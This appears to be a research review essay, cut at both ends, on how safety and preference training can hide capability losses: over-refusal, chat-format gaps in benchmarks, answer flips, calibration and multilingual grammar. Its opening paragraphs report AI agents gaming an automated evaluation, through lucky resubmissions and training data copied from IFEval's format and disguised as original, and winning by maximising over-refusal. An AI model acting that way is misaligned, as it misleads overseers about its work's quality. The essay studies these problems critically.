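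The study's runs on larger models give better evidence. Chen and colleagues had twelve agents work for a week on GLM-4-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and twelve more on Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion. These agents tackled ten failures at once, and the researchers added further gates, including one for over-refusal. On GLM-4-32B, the gates rejected 73 submissions, 63 of them for over-refusal alone. All 63 would have passed if the only gates had been MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval. The highest-scoring submission, which failed the over-refusal gate, scored 48 out of 100 for safety, while the best one that passed every gate scored 22. So the agents could get a much better safety score by weakening an ability that the three benchmarks do not measure.

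The winners of those two runs were also right at the limit for over-refusal. A judge model rated over-refusal from 1 to 10, and a submission failed if its whole interval lay above a limit set by the untrained model. On GLM-4-32B, the limit was 1.024 and the winner's interval began at 1.024. On Qwen2.5-72B, the limit was 1.005 and the winner's interval began at 1.004. The excess refusals were tiny in absolute terms, but one would expect winners to end up at the limit if refusing a little more always helps the score.

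A monitor also found agents deliberately cheating on the gate or the scoring in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and one of those agents planned how to describe its data so it would not look like a copy of IFEval. Training on IFEval's format could keep the IFEval score up without protecting instruction following in general. The cheating had little effect on the results, since only one lucky resubmission reached the top three for the failure it targeted and none became a reported winner.

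Many agents tried to protect general ability. Nearly two thirds of the methods included some kind of anchor, such as a penalty for drifting from the original model or ordinary instruction data mixed into the training. Anchors can protect abilities that nobody tests, as long as the ordinary data exercises them. They are a reason to expect less hidden damage than the 150-candidate search alone would suggest.

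### The researchers' other checks

Chen and colleagues checked the safety gains far more thoroughly than is usual in most papers. For each failure, they withheld one benchmark from the agents, and the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. They also ran Petri, a tool in which one model invents multi-turn scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another model rates the result. The selected methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. The gains on the withheld benchmarks also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

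These results make it unlikely that the agents merely learned to pass particular safety tests. They are much weaker evidence about whether abilities were lost, because a model can behave better in an audit while getting worse at the tasks it is used for. In the larger runs, the researchers had to add a gate for coherence, because the judge would find nothing harmful in incoherent output. One of the ten searches trained models to signal uncertainty and included a calibration measure among its targets, but the capability gate did not check calibration in the other nine.

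The researchers acknowledge that their methods "may harm unmeasured capabilities", but the abstract of their first release describes the agents as "preserving general capability". Chen and colleagues' blog summary softens this to "largely preserving". Anthropic's public announcement goes further, saying that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". It later concedes that accepted methods may have damaged important abilities outside the limited set that the team checked. Even within that set, IFEval scores fell for all ten winners, which is hard to reconcile with "without degrading".

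## Benchmark scores that hold while answers change

The instruction-following losses in the automated search showed up in the IFEval scores. But a benchmark can also miss damage to the ability it is supposed to measure, either because of how its questions are posed or because new right answers cancel out new wrong ones.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

Some safety methods train a model's activations directly. The aim is a model that works normally on harmless requests but breaks down when it starts to answer a harmful one, so that even a successful jailbreak produces nothing useful. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, compared three such methods: circuit breakers, RepBend and their own triplet method. Leaving out one further term, RepBend trains the model to lower

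½·‖b′ − b‖ − α·‖h′ − h‖ − β·S,

where b and b′ are the activations on harmless text before and after training, h and h′ are those on harmful text, S measures how similar the harmful activations are to each other, and α and β set the balance. Lowering this quantity keeps harmless activations in place, pushes harmful ones away from where they were and bunches them together. The middle term has no lower limit, so the training keeps pushing until somebody stops it. The other two methods stop pushing once the harmful activations have moved far enough.

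On Llama 3 8B, RepBend cut the success rate of a standard automated attack from 31% to 3%. The capability scores below are percentages for the same model.

| Benchmark | Answer format | Original | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Written | 75.4 | 75.4 | 49.1 | 74.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Written | 46.4 | 48.2 | 2.1 | 45.7 |
| TruthfulQA, one right option | Multiple choice | 36.2 | 37.0 | 41.0 | 40.8 |
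| TruthfulQA, several right options | Multiple choice | 51.7 | 51.6 | 60.1 | 55.4 |
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 63.7 | 63.6 | 60.3 | 63.9 |
| ARC Easy | Multiple choice | 81.6 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 81.3 |
| HellaSwag | Multiple choice | 57.8 | 57.5 | 60.6 | 59.6 |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. The RepBend model almost never gave an acceptable answer when it had to write one, yet it scored higher than the original model when it chose from a list. Running only the five multiple-choice tests would have shown an average gain of 2.4 points. Brazilek and Tidmarsh ran only one capability benchmark, HellaSwag, on their animal-compassion model, and its score rose by almost three points.

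The failed GSM8K answers that Simko and colleagues published help explain the difference. In one problem, a garden has 50 ants and half as many bugs. The model correctly starts to work out half of 50, then produces a long string of repeated syllables such as "isel" and "ille". Another answer breaks down the same way during a count of wolves and cougars. This looks like the breakdown that the training encourages on harmful requests, but here it happens during harmless arithmetic. Multiple-choice scoring misses it because it only compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options.

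Simko and colleagues have an interest in RepBend, a rival method, doing badly, but they tested the model that its developers had released. The damage also depends on the model. On Mistral 7B, RepBend raised GSM8K by 0.4 points and lowered written TruthfulQA by only 3.9. Finding little damage in one model is therefore weak evidence that the method is harmless in another.

### Scores that bypass the chat format

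Chat applications add markers to a user's message to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Many benchmarks leave out these markers and test how the model continues plain text, such as a question followed by the word "Answer".

Earlier research found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of the assistant's reply. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks scored without the chat format as "largely insensitive to safety training", because a model whose prompt contains no assistant turn may never enter the situation in which it learned to behave differently.

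Their own method, ShallowDefend, defends against attackers who spread a harmful request over several messages. Instructions at the start of the conversation tell the model to write down the user's likely intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then a reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the right decision on the last turn. In one version, a simple rule checks the decision against whether the conversation is known to be harmful. In the other, a judge model rates the reply. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, where "plain-text average" covers MMLU, HellaSwag, Winogrande (common sense), GSM8K, TruthfulQA and IFEval. XSTest and XSB measure over-refusal, so lower is better.

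| Version | Plain-text average | XSTest, refused | XSB, refused | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.3 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 6.20 |
| Instructions only (rule version) | 66.3 | 8.0% | 33.8% | 5.61 |
| Trained with the rule | 66.8 | 20.4% | 54.4% | 5.86 |
| Trained with the judge | 65.8 | 21.6% | 50.0% | 5.21 |

The plain-text average barely moved, while refusals on XSTest doubled. The model trained with the rule refused 51 of the 250 prompts, up from 25, which is unlikely to be luck. The MT-Bench results are less certain because each score has a margin of error of about 0.4. The fall to 5.21 is probably not noise, but the fall to 5.86 could be.

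The second row of the table is the best evidence that the plain-text tests bypass part of the method. The model in that row has the original weights and differs only in its instructions. The plain-text tests leave the instructions out, so they cannot measure any effect, good or bad, that the instructions have. All six of the model's plain-text scores match the original's to two decimal places. The same is true of Qwen3-8B, the other model in the study, even though the instructions raised its XSB refusals from 15.6% to 37.9% and its MT-Bench score from 6.08 to 7.33.

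Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the flat scores that their method "leaves the underlying capabilities of the model intact". The scores are decent evidence that the knowledge is still there, because training changed the weights and the plain-text tests use those weights. They are much weaker evidence that a user will benefit from that knowledge in a chat window with the ShallowDefend instructions in place. The automated search in the previous section has a milder form of this problem, since its gate also gave MMLU questions without the chat format.

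Scoring choices can also create a loss that isn't real. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that picks the final answer out of a model's GSM8K replies, and accuracy on the same replies rose from 23% to 57%. A low score therefore needs to be checked by reading some of the failed answers, as Simko and colleagues did for RepBend.

### Flips: when gains hide losses

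Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. After an intervention, 17 of those 60 answers become wrong ("break") and 17 of the other 40 become right ("heal"). The score is still 60, but 34 answers have "flipped" between right and wrong.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, proposed measuring how much a compressed model differs from the original by counting flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Compression stores a model's weights less precisely, or removes some of them, so that the model runs faster or on cheaper hardware. Across seven benchmarks, six ways of storing weights less precisely changed accuracy by no more than about two points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the MMLU figure by 43%.

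Singh looked for the same pattern in published results, using 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy. Answers still flipped in 128 of those 145, and the median share of flipped answers across all 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, which closely resembles the example above, 34 of the 198 answers on one MMLU subject went from right to wrong and 34 went from wrong to right. Singh warns against treating this case as typical, because equal counts arise by chance more easily on a small test and the model came from the noisier part of the data.

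Across the 1,707 comparisons, the median share of flips was 12%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. The ratio of flips to accuracy change changed little with better compression. Median flips fell from 13.7% in models that volunteers compressed in about 2023 to 4.8% in one company's newer releases, but accuracy changes shrank by almost the same factor. The data include only what people chose to publish, so they are not a representative sample of compressed models.

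Breaks and heals nearly balance, even though a wrong answer has only one way to become right, because wrong answers change more often. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the "top margin", the gap in probability between the model's top two options. A small disturbance can easily swap two options that are nearly level, and the gap tends to be smaller when the model is wrong. On MMLU, one 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B changed 5.0% of the original's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. If the original gets 60% right, about 3 questions in 100 break. In about 5 more, a wrong answer changes, and if a little over a third of those become right, about 2 heal and the score falls by only about one point.

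This explanation also makes flips less alarming, because many of them happen on questions where the model was close to undecided and need not mean that it has lost knowledge. Dutta and colleagues call flips "only a warning" and looked for visible damage separately. On MT-Bench, Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 before compression and between 6.80 and 7.23 afterwards, depending on the method. When asked to turn phone ratings into letter grades, one compressed version gave a B to a phone rated 8.2 and a B+ to one rated 8.0. Smaller models sometimes scored higher after compression, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in the grading.

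Their other measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, detects changes that have not yet altered the answer. At each point in a text, the original model gives a probability P(x) to every possible next token x, and the changed model gives it Q(x). The divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

which is zero only if the two models agree on every probability. Dutta and colleagues average it over the tokens of every answer option and then over all the questions. In a simplified case with two tokens, suppose the original gives 90% to A and 10% to B, and the changed model gives 60% and 40%. Both models answer A, so nothing flips, but the divergence is 0.23. In practice, the two measures rank compressed models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU. Flips are easier to understand and need only the record of right and wrong answers.

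### What carries over from compression

Compression is meant to preserve a model's behaviour, so any change is unwelcome, but an alignment intervention is supposed to change behaviour. A large KL divergence on requests for help with a poison may just mean that the intervention worked. Distance measures therefore make sense for alignment only on material that the intervention should not affect, such as school mathematics or history questions.

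Accuracy can stay the same while answers flip between right and wrong, whether the cause is compression or training. But the typical flip rates for compression don't carry over to training. Compression acts a little like random noise, which is partly why its gains and losses balance. Training pushes a model in a particular direction, so it could flip fewer answers, or flip many and mostly for the worse.

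Outsiders can count flips only if they have the models' answers to individual questions. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, and none came with these answers for the tasks it was based on. Simko and colleagues and Ma and colleagues also report changes in total scores rather than flips, so it is unclear how many answers changed where the totals stayed flat.

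### Forgetting after post-training

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted breaks and heals for post-training itself. They compared almost 30 models with their versions before that training, using 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Most models reasoned in writing before choosing an option. Harmon and colleagues call breaks "forgetting" and heals "backward transfer", and argue that the two should not cancel out because remembering one American president does not make up for forgetting another.

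Guessing complicates the count. A model that guessed correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards has forgotten nothing. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. With accuracy a₀ before training, the share of lucky guesses is (1 − a₀)/(k − 1). If a₁ is the accuracy afterwards, the share of questions that break through luck alone is

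(1 − a₀)/(k − 1) · (1 − a₁).

They subtract this from the observed breaks. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and 10% of answers break, the correction is 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2%, which leaves 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, which does not match its formula.) The correction for heals is the same size, so applying both usually leaves the net change in accuracy unchanged.

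The formula also assumes that a model guesses afresh after training. A lightly changed model may well repeat its earlier guess. If it does, the correction removes too much and understates forgetting. The compression results give some reason to suspect this, since the 4-bit Llama 2 model kept almost 87% of the original's wrong answers. If it had guessed afresh at random among four options, it would have kept about a quarter or a third of them. But Harmon and colleagues let their models choose words partly at random, so some answers would change even between two runs of the same model.

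The table shows a selection of their results, as corrected percentages of all questions.

| Training | Model | Broke | Healed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 3B | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 14B | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5 3B | 6.8 | 5.1 |
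| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5 32B | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Reasoning, from a pretrained model | QwQ 32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning, small data set | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning, small data set | s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning, large data set | INTELLECT-2 32B | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning, large data set | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Instruction tuning is the closest of these to an alignment intervention. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised accuracy by less than one point but changed more than a tenth of all answers from right to wrong. Losses and gains were even closer to equal on a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that had already specialised in code, where instruction tuning changed 8.9% of answers from right to wrong and 8.6% from wrong to right.

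Larger models usually forgot less, most clearly in the s1.1 family, where breaks fell from 7.7% to 5.3% and then 3.9% as the models grew. The trend was weaker for instruction tuning. It hardly appeared for further pretraining on code, where the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models forgot more than the smallest one. The effects of reasoning training on large data sets varied so much that Harmon and colleagues found no single factor to explain them. INTELLECT-2 hardly differed from its starting point, which suggests that randomness between runs accounts for little more than 1% of breaks in a strong 32-billion-parameter model, although it may account for more in weaker ones.

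Gains and losses varied by subject. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning changed the answers to 19.3% of mathematics questions from wrong to right and 7.3% from right to wrong. In the category called "Culture", it changed only 3.9% from wrong to right and 25.3% from right to wrong. That category contains just two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations, so the result doesn't show that the model forgot a quarter of what it knew about culture. It is still a good reason to look at results by subject as well as the average.

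Some of the apparent forgetting may also come from the test format. Models trained to reason about code sometimes answered with a number when the instructions asked for a letter, or put the answer inside a program. When Harmon and colleagues replaced worked examples with a chat-style prompt, models with further pretraining on code appeared to forget much more, largely for the same reason. They accept that a badly formatted answer may mean the model still has the knowledge but failed to produce it. A user would still notice the problem, but the solution might be to train the model to follow instructions better rather than to teach it the facts again.

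## Preference training and calibration

Preference training can change how confident a model is in its answers without changing the answers themselves. Accuracy and flips describe only the answers, so they don't capture this change, and none of the six capability suites compared earlier would have shown it.

### Expected calibration error

To measure calibration, researchers usually sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, then compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the gaps:

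ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

|B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. An ECE of 0.1 means accuracy and confidence differ by ten percentage points on average. Ten bins are typical, but three are enough for an example. Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions before and after preference training, and the training doesn't change any of its answers.

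| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Added to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, low | 40 | 50% | 22 (55%) | 0.02 |
| Before, middle | 30 | 70% | 20 (67%) | 0.01 |
| Before, high | 30 | 90% | 26 (87%) | 0.01 |
| After, low | 10 | 50% | 5 (50%) | 0 |
| After, middle | 20 | 70% | 12 (60%) | 0.02 |
| After, high | 70 | 95% | 51 (73%) | 0.155 |

The model gets 68 questions right both before and after preference training, but its ECE rises from 0.04 to 0.175. A user who checks every answer outside the high-confidence bin would check 70 answers and miss 4 errors before the training, but check 30 and miss 19 after it.

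A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without being useful. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained a model only to lower its ECE on four-option questions. The model drifted towards random guessing, with an ECE close to zero and an accuracy of 25%.

### Probabilities, stated confidence and agreement

The formula requires a confidence for each answer. On a multiple-choice test, researchers can read the probability that the model gives to each letter. Confidence is harder to measure for written answers, because the model may divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which mean the same thing.

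Another option is to ask the model how sure it is. This stated confidence is generated text, so a model can write "60%" while giving those characters a probability of nearly 1. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a way to train models to state their confidence both before and after they reason about a question.

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and seeing how often the answers agree. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, often using another language model. They took the largest group's share as the model's confidence, so if 35 of the 50 answers are Paris, the model is 70% confident in Paris.

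Nearly all the results below concern token probabilities or agreement. They may not apply to stated confidence, which instruction tuning can improve, according to some earlier research.

### The early evidence

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on many multiple-choice tests, as long as the prompt listed the options with letters. They also ran "a quick experiment" on models they had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, which looked badly miscalibrated. This did not surprise them, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward.

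A simple correction called temperature scaling largely fixed the problem. A model gives each option i a raw score z_i and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T first:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

A temperature T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. At T = 2.5, the value Kadavath and colleagues used, a 99% to 1% split between two options becomes 86% to 14%. The order of the options stays the same, so the model's answers and accuracy do not change. The same T worked for three tests, which suggests that RLHF had mostly exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might do damage that adjusting the temperature cannot undo.

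OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows how a capability check can miss a loss of calibration. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of its exams before RLHF and 74.0% afterwards, and OpenAI concluded that post-training does not substantially alter capability. But the report's calibration plots show that the model was well calibrated before RLHF and poorly calibrated after it, and they have become a standard example of this side effect.

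In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) attribute poor calibration to instruction tuning, which comes before RLHF. They trained LLaMA-7B, an open model, on instructions and measured its ECE on next-word prediction, facts from Wikipedia and MMLU. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. Calibration worsened further with repeated passes over the data, and it was worse with machine-written instructions than with more varied ones written by volunteers. Subsequent RLHF did little further harm.

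That last result is weaker than it looks. Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Their own instruction-tuning experiments had shown that LoRA damages calibration much less than full training does. They also started RLHF from the model that instruction tuning had harmed most, so heavier preference training on a less damaged model could well have had a larger effect.

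### Steady accuracy and rising confidence

Later measurements on officially released models show a much larger change. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions on MMLU-Pro.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
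| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy changed by at most three points, while expected calibration error (ECE) rose at least fivefold in every model. On GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%. These comparisons cover all of post-training, so they can't show which stage caused the changes.

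Models also become overconfident when they write their answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models before and after post-training on about 22,000 trivia questions, using the average token probability of each answer as the model's confidence. Expected calibration error rose from 0.02–0.10 to 0.26–0.40. The exact size of the increase is doubtful because the paper's accuracy figures conflict. Mistral 7B's accuracy falls from 52% to 42% in the main table, but rises by about ten points or more on both tests when they are reported separately.

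Huang and colleagues emphasise confident errors, meaning wrong answers given with a probability of at least 95%. In Tulu 3, an openly documented series of training stages for Llama 3.1 8B, these rose from 63 to 852. Confident right answers also became more common, rising from 6.5% of all questions to 24.6%, so the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from about 4% to 13%. A well-calibrated model would be wrong on no more than 5% of its confident answers, so the final model is clearly overconfident, though less so than one might infer from the thirteenfold increase in confident errors.

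### When every answer is the same

Preference training can also make a model's answers less varied, which undermines any measure of confidence based on agreement between them. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions and grouped answers with similar spelling. All ten answers fell into a single group on 1.0% of questions for the pretrained version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the post-trained version. The average number of groups per question fell from 9.3 to 3.6.

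When all ten answers agree, the measured confidence is 100% whether they are right or wrong, so it cannot help a user find the errors. Token probabilities still helped a little on such questions. When a wrong answer was compared with a right one, the wrong one was less certain by this measure about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A model that knows the capital of France should name it every time, so uniform answers are not always a fault. Liu's measure counts uniform answers whether or not they are correct. It therefore shows a loss of variety, but it shows overconfidence only if the uniform answers are often wrong.

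The 28.5% also depends heavily on how Liu measured it. Liu limited answers to 40 tokens, and raising the limit to 200 on 50 of the questions cut the share with uniform answers from 32% to 8%. Longer answers have more room to differ in wording, so part of this drop comes from the grouping method. When Liu instead grouped answers by whether each logically implied the other, only 6% to 9% of the 200 questions had uniform answers.

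Liu's description of the method also contains an error. Liu says that two answers join a group if their similarity reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold can then only split groups, which should make uniform answers rarer. Yet their reported share rises from 28% to 55% as the threshold goes from 0.3 to 0.5. The thresholds may be distances rather than similarities. The comparison between the two versions of Qwen3-14B is more reliable than either percentage, because Liu used the same rule for both.

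Other models lost far less variety. The post-trained Llama 3.2 3B gave uniform answers on 5.5% of questions, Mistral 7B on 1.0% and Tulu 3 on 0.5%.

### Why the studies disagree

The table compares studies that measured models after each training stage. The Zephyr series starts from Mistral 7B and ends with a model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on ranked pairs of answers.

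| Study | Model | Measure | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | ECE from token probabilities | Worse | Little further change |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Zephyr | Calibration error from agreement | Fairly well calibrated | Much worse |
| Liu | Zephyr | Questions with uniform answers | 0% to 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Liu | Tulu 3 | Questions with uniform answers | 0% to 0% | 0.5% |
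| Huang and colleagues | Tulu 3 | Confident errors | 63 to 258 | 621, then 852 after a further stage |

There is a good theoretical reason to suspect that preference training harms calibration more than instruction tuning does. Pretraining and instruction tuning both reward a model for giving high probability to the text that comes next. A model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time could do better at this task by lowering its confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining will usually find such an easy improvement. Their argument holds only if the model can tell from the question how its answers will be distributed. When pretrained models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a weak plurality of their answers.

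DPO doesn't have the same built-in correction. Its loss on a pair of answers is −ln σ(βΔ), where Δ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer, β is a constant and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so no finite Δ minimises it unless the data also contains the same pair ranked the other way. A model can therefore become almost certain about a choice on which people would split 70 to 30. Xiao and colleagues argue that this overconfidence carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model strongly favours one letter whether or not it is right.

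The theory does not rule out instruction tuning as a cause of miscalibration, since a model can become calibrated on its training data and miscalibrated elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues made three passes over a small, fairly uniform set of instructions, which could easily cause this. By contrast, *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found much better calibration after supervised training than after reinforcement learning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same for Qwen3-4B, with DPO also doing worse than supervised training on identical data. But its supervised training used labelled answers to its test tasks, and its DPO training was quite unlike training on human preferences, because the rejected answer in the mathematics and trivia pairs was an empty string.

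Even within the Zephyr series, Liu's claim that DPO is the main cause is only partly right. Uniform answers became more common mostly at the DPO stage, but on only five more questions out of 200. The average number of answer groups fell by about 0.6 at each of the two stages.

The training recipes also differ. Liu points out that Tulu 3 used a more varied preference data set than Zephyr, corrected for answer length, and then added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. After those later stages, Tulu 3's average number of answer groups was slightly higher than after instruction tuning. Model family and size may also matter, but Qwen's developers have not published the intermediate versions of Qwen3-14B that would help separate their effects from the recipe's.

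The most striking disagreement, over Tulu 3, comes from the choice of measure. By Liu's measure, the model lost almost no variety, but Huang and colleagues found it overconfident, as did Xiao and colleagues, who measured an ECE of 0.195 on multiple-choice questions for its DPO-trained version. Liu let the model write a sentence or two and compared the spelling of its answers, while the others looked at the probability of a short name or a single letter. The results are compatible because a model can phrase an answer in many ways and still be far too sure of the fact.

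The difficulty of the test also affects ECE. A model that is 95% confident about everything has an ECE of 0.05 on a test where it gets 90% right, and 0.55 on a test where it gets 40% right. This may be why Xiao and colleagues found the official Llama 3.1 8B decently calibrated, while Hu and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.32 for it on GPQA, where it got only 29% right.

The chat format contributes more to the rise in confident errors than Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They attribute most of the rise to changed weights, since some of it remained when they removed the chat markers. But on Llama 3 8B, confident errors went from 18 before post-training to 637 with the chat format and only 108 without it. By those figures, the changed weights alone account for about 15% of the increase. On Qwen3-8B they account for about a third, and on Mistral 7B for about half.

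### Repairs and what they cost

Temperature scaling is the least demanding way to repair calibration. It requires access to the model's probabilities and some labelled questions for choosing the temperature, T, and it doesn't change the weights. Xiao and colleagues compared it with calibration-aware fine-tuning, in which they trained four poorly calibrated models on the correct answers to 3,000 multiple-choice questions. They used one mixture of tests to choose T and to fine-tune the models, and also measured ECE on ARC-Challenge, which was not in that mixture.

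| Model | Same tests: original | With temperature | Fine-tuned | ARC-Challenge: original | With temperature | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

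Fine-tuning calibrated all four models better than temperature scaling did when the test questions were like the training questions. On ARC-Challenge, it did clearly better on two models and no better on the other two. It also raised accuracy by one to four points on questions like those in training, and needed only two graphics cards. A judge model preferred the fine-tuned models' replies between 46% and 62% of the time, so conversation did not suffer much. Xiao and colleagues measured calibration, accuracy and preferred replies, none of which would show whether a model had started to answer harmful requests.

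Hu and colleagues averaged each model's weights from before and after post-training. This requires no training, and Lin and colleagues had already tried it as a remedy for lost accuracy. With 90% of the weight on the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, ECE on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 0.198 to 0.074, while accuracy stayed at about 51%. However, averaging also moves the model back towards one without safety training. Hu and colleagues found that toxicity increased as they gave the pretrained model more weight, and they urge thorough safety tests before anyone uses such a model. The method also requires both sets of weights, so customers who can only reach a model over the internet can't use it.

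Huang and colleagues changed DPO to cap how strongly the model can come to prefer one answer. Compared with ordinary DPO, this reduced confident errors by 35% after eight passes over the data, but by only 2.4% after one pass, which is closer to normal practice. The cap prevents some further damage but does little for a model that is already overconfident. Telling Llama 3 8B to admit doubt was worse, because it removed 5.6% of confident errors and lost about a third of the right answers.

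Lost variety is harder to restore. When Liu raised the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 on 50 questions, the share of questions with uniform answers fell only from 62% to 38%. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes addressing the problem during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives every wrong answer a reward of zero, even if all the wrong answers agree. The proposed method adds a reward for right answers that agree with the other samples and for wrong answers that differ from them.

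### Refusal training, unlearning and steering

Few studies seem to measure calibration before and after narrower safety interventions. For refusal training, the closest is the 2022 experiment by Kadavath and colleagues, but its RLHF models were trained to be helpful as well as harmless, so it can't show how much of the damage to calibration came from learning to refuse.

For unlearning, *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports ECE, but apparently to assess the confidence scores its method uses to work out which facts a model knows. Temperature scaling makes those scores more reliable. A temperature of 1.6 lowered the ECE of Qwen3.5-27B from 0.144 to 0.062. These figures don't show whether unlearning then changed the model's calibration on other subjects. None of the studies in this section measured a model under activation steering.

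Calibration matters particularly for unlearning because a model that loses a fact may either become unsure or give a wrong answer with full confidence, and accuracy scores don't distinguish the two.

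## Post-training and languages other than English

Almost every test described so far is in English. According to *English is Not All You Need* (2026), so is most post-training data. A model could therefore get worse at Hebrew or Latvian without any sign of it on MMLU, GSM8K or IFEval. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) looked for such losses in 101 languages. They compared base models from six open families, which have only been pretrained, with the developers' post-trained chat versions.

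### A grammar test in 101 languages

Their test, MultiBLiMP, consists of 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in one word. One English pair is "The points system acts as a guide" and "The points system act as a guide". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. All the pairs test agreement, which is whether a verb or participle matches its subject in number, person or gender, so the results may not apply to other parts of grammar.

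*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) makes the pairs automatically from sentences with grammatical annotations. A program finds the subject and verb, then swaps in another form of the verb. In some languages the new sentence is still correct. Turkish verbs, for example, are usually singular even after a plural subject. The program therefore counts how often subjects and verbs match in each language and drops the kinds of agreement that speakers don't use consistently.

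Chen and Jumelet scored the models in four ways. These are the average accuracies for the largest model in each family, with every language weighted equally.

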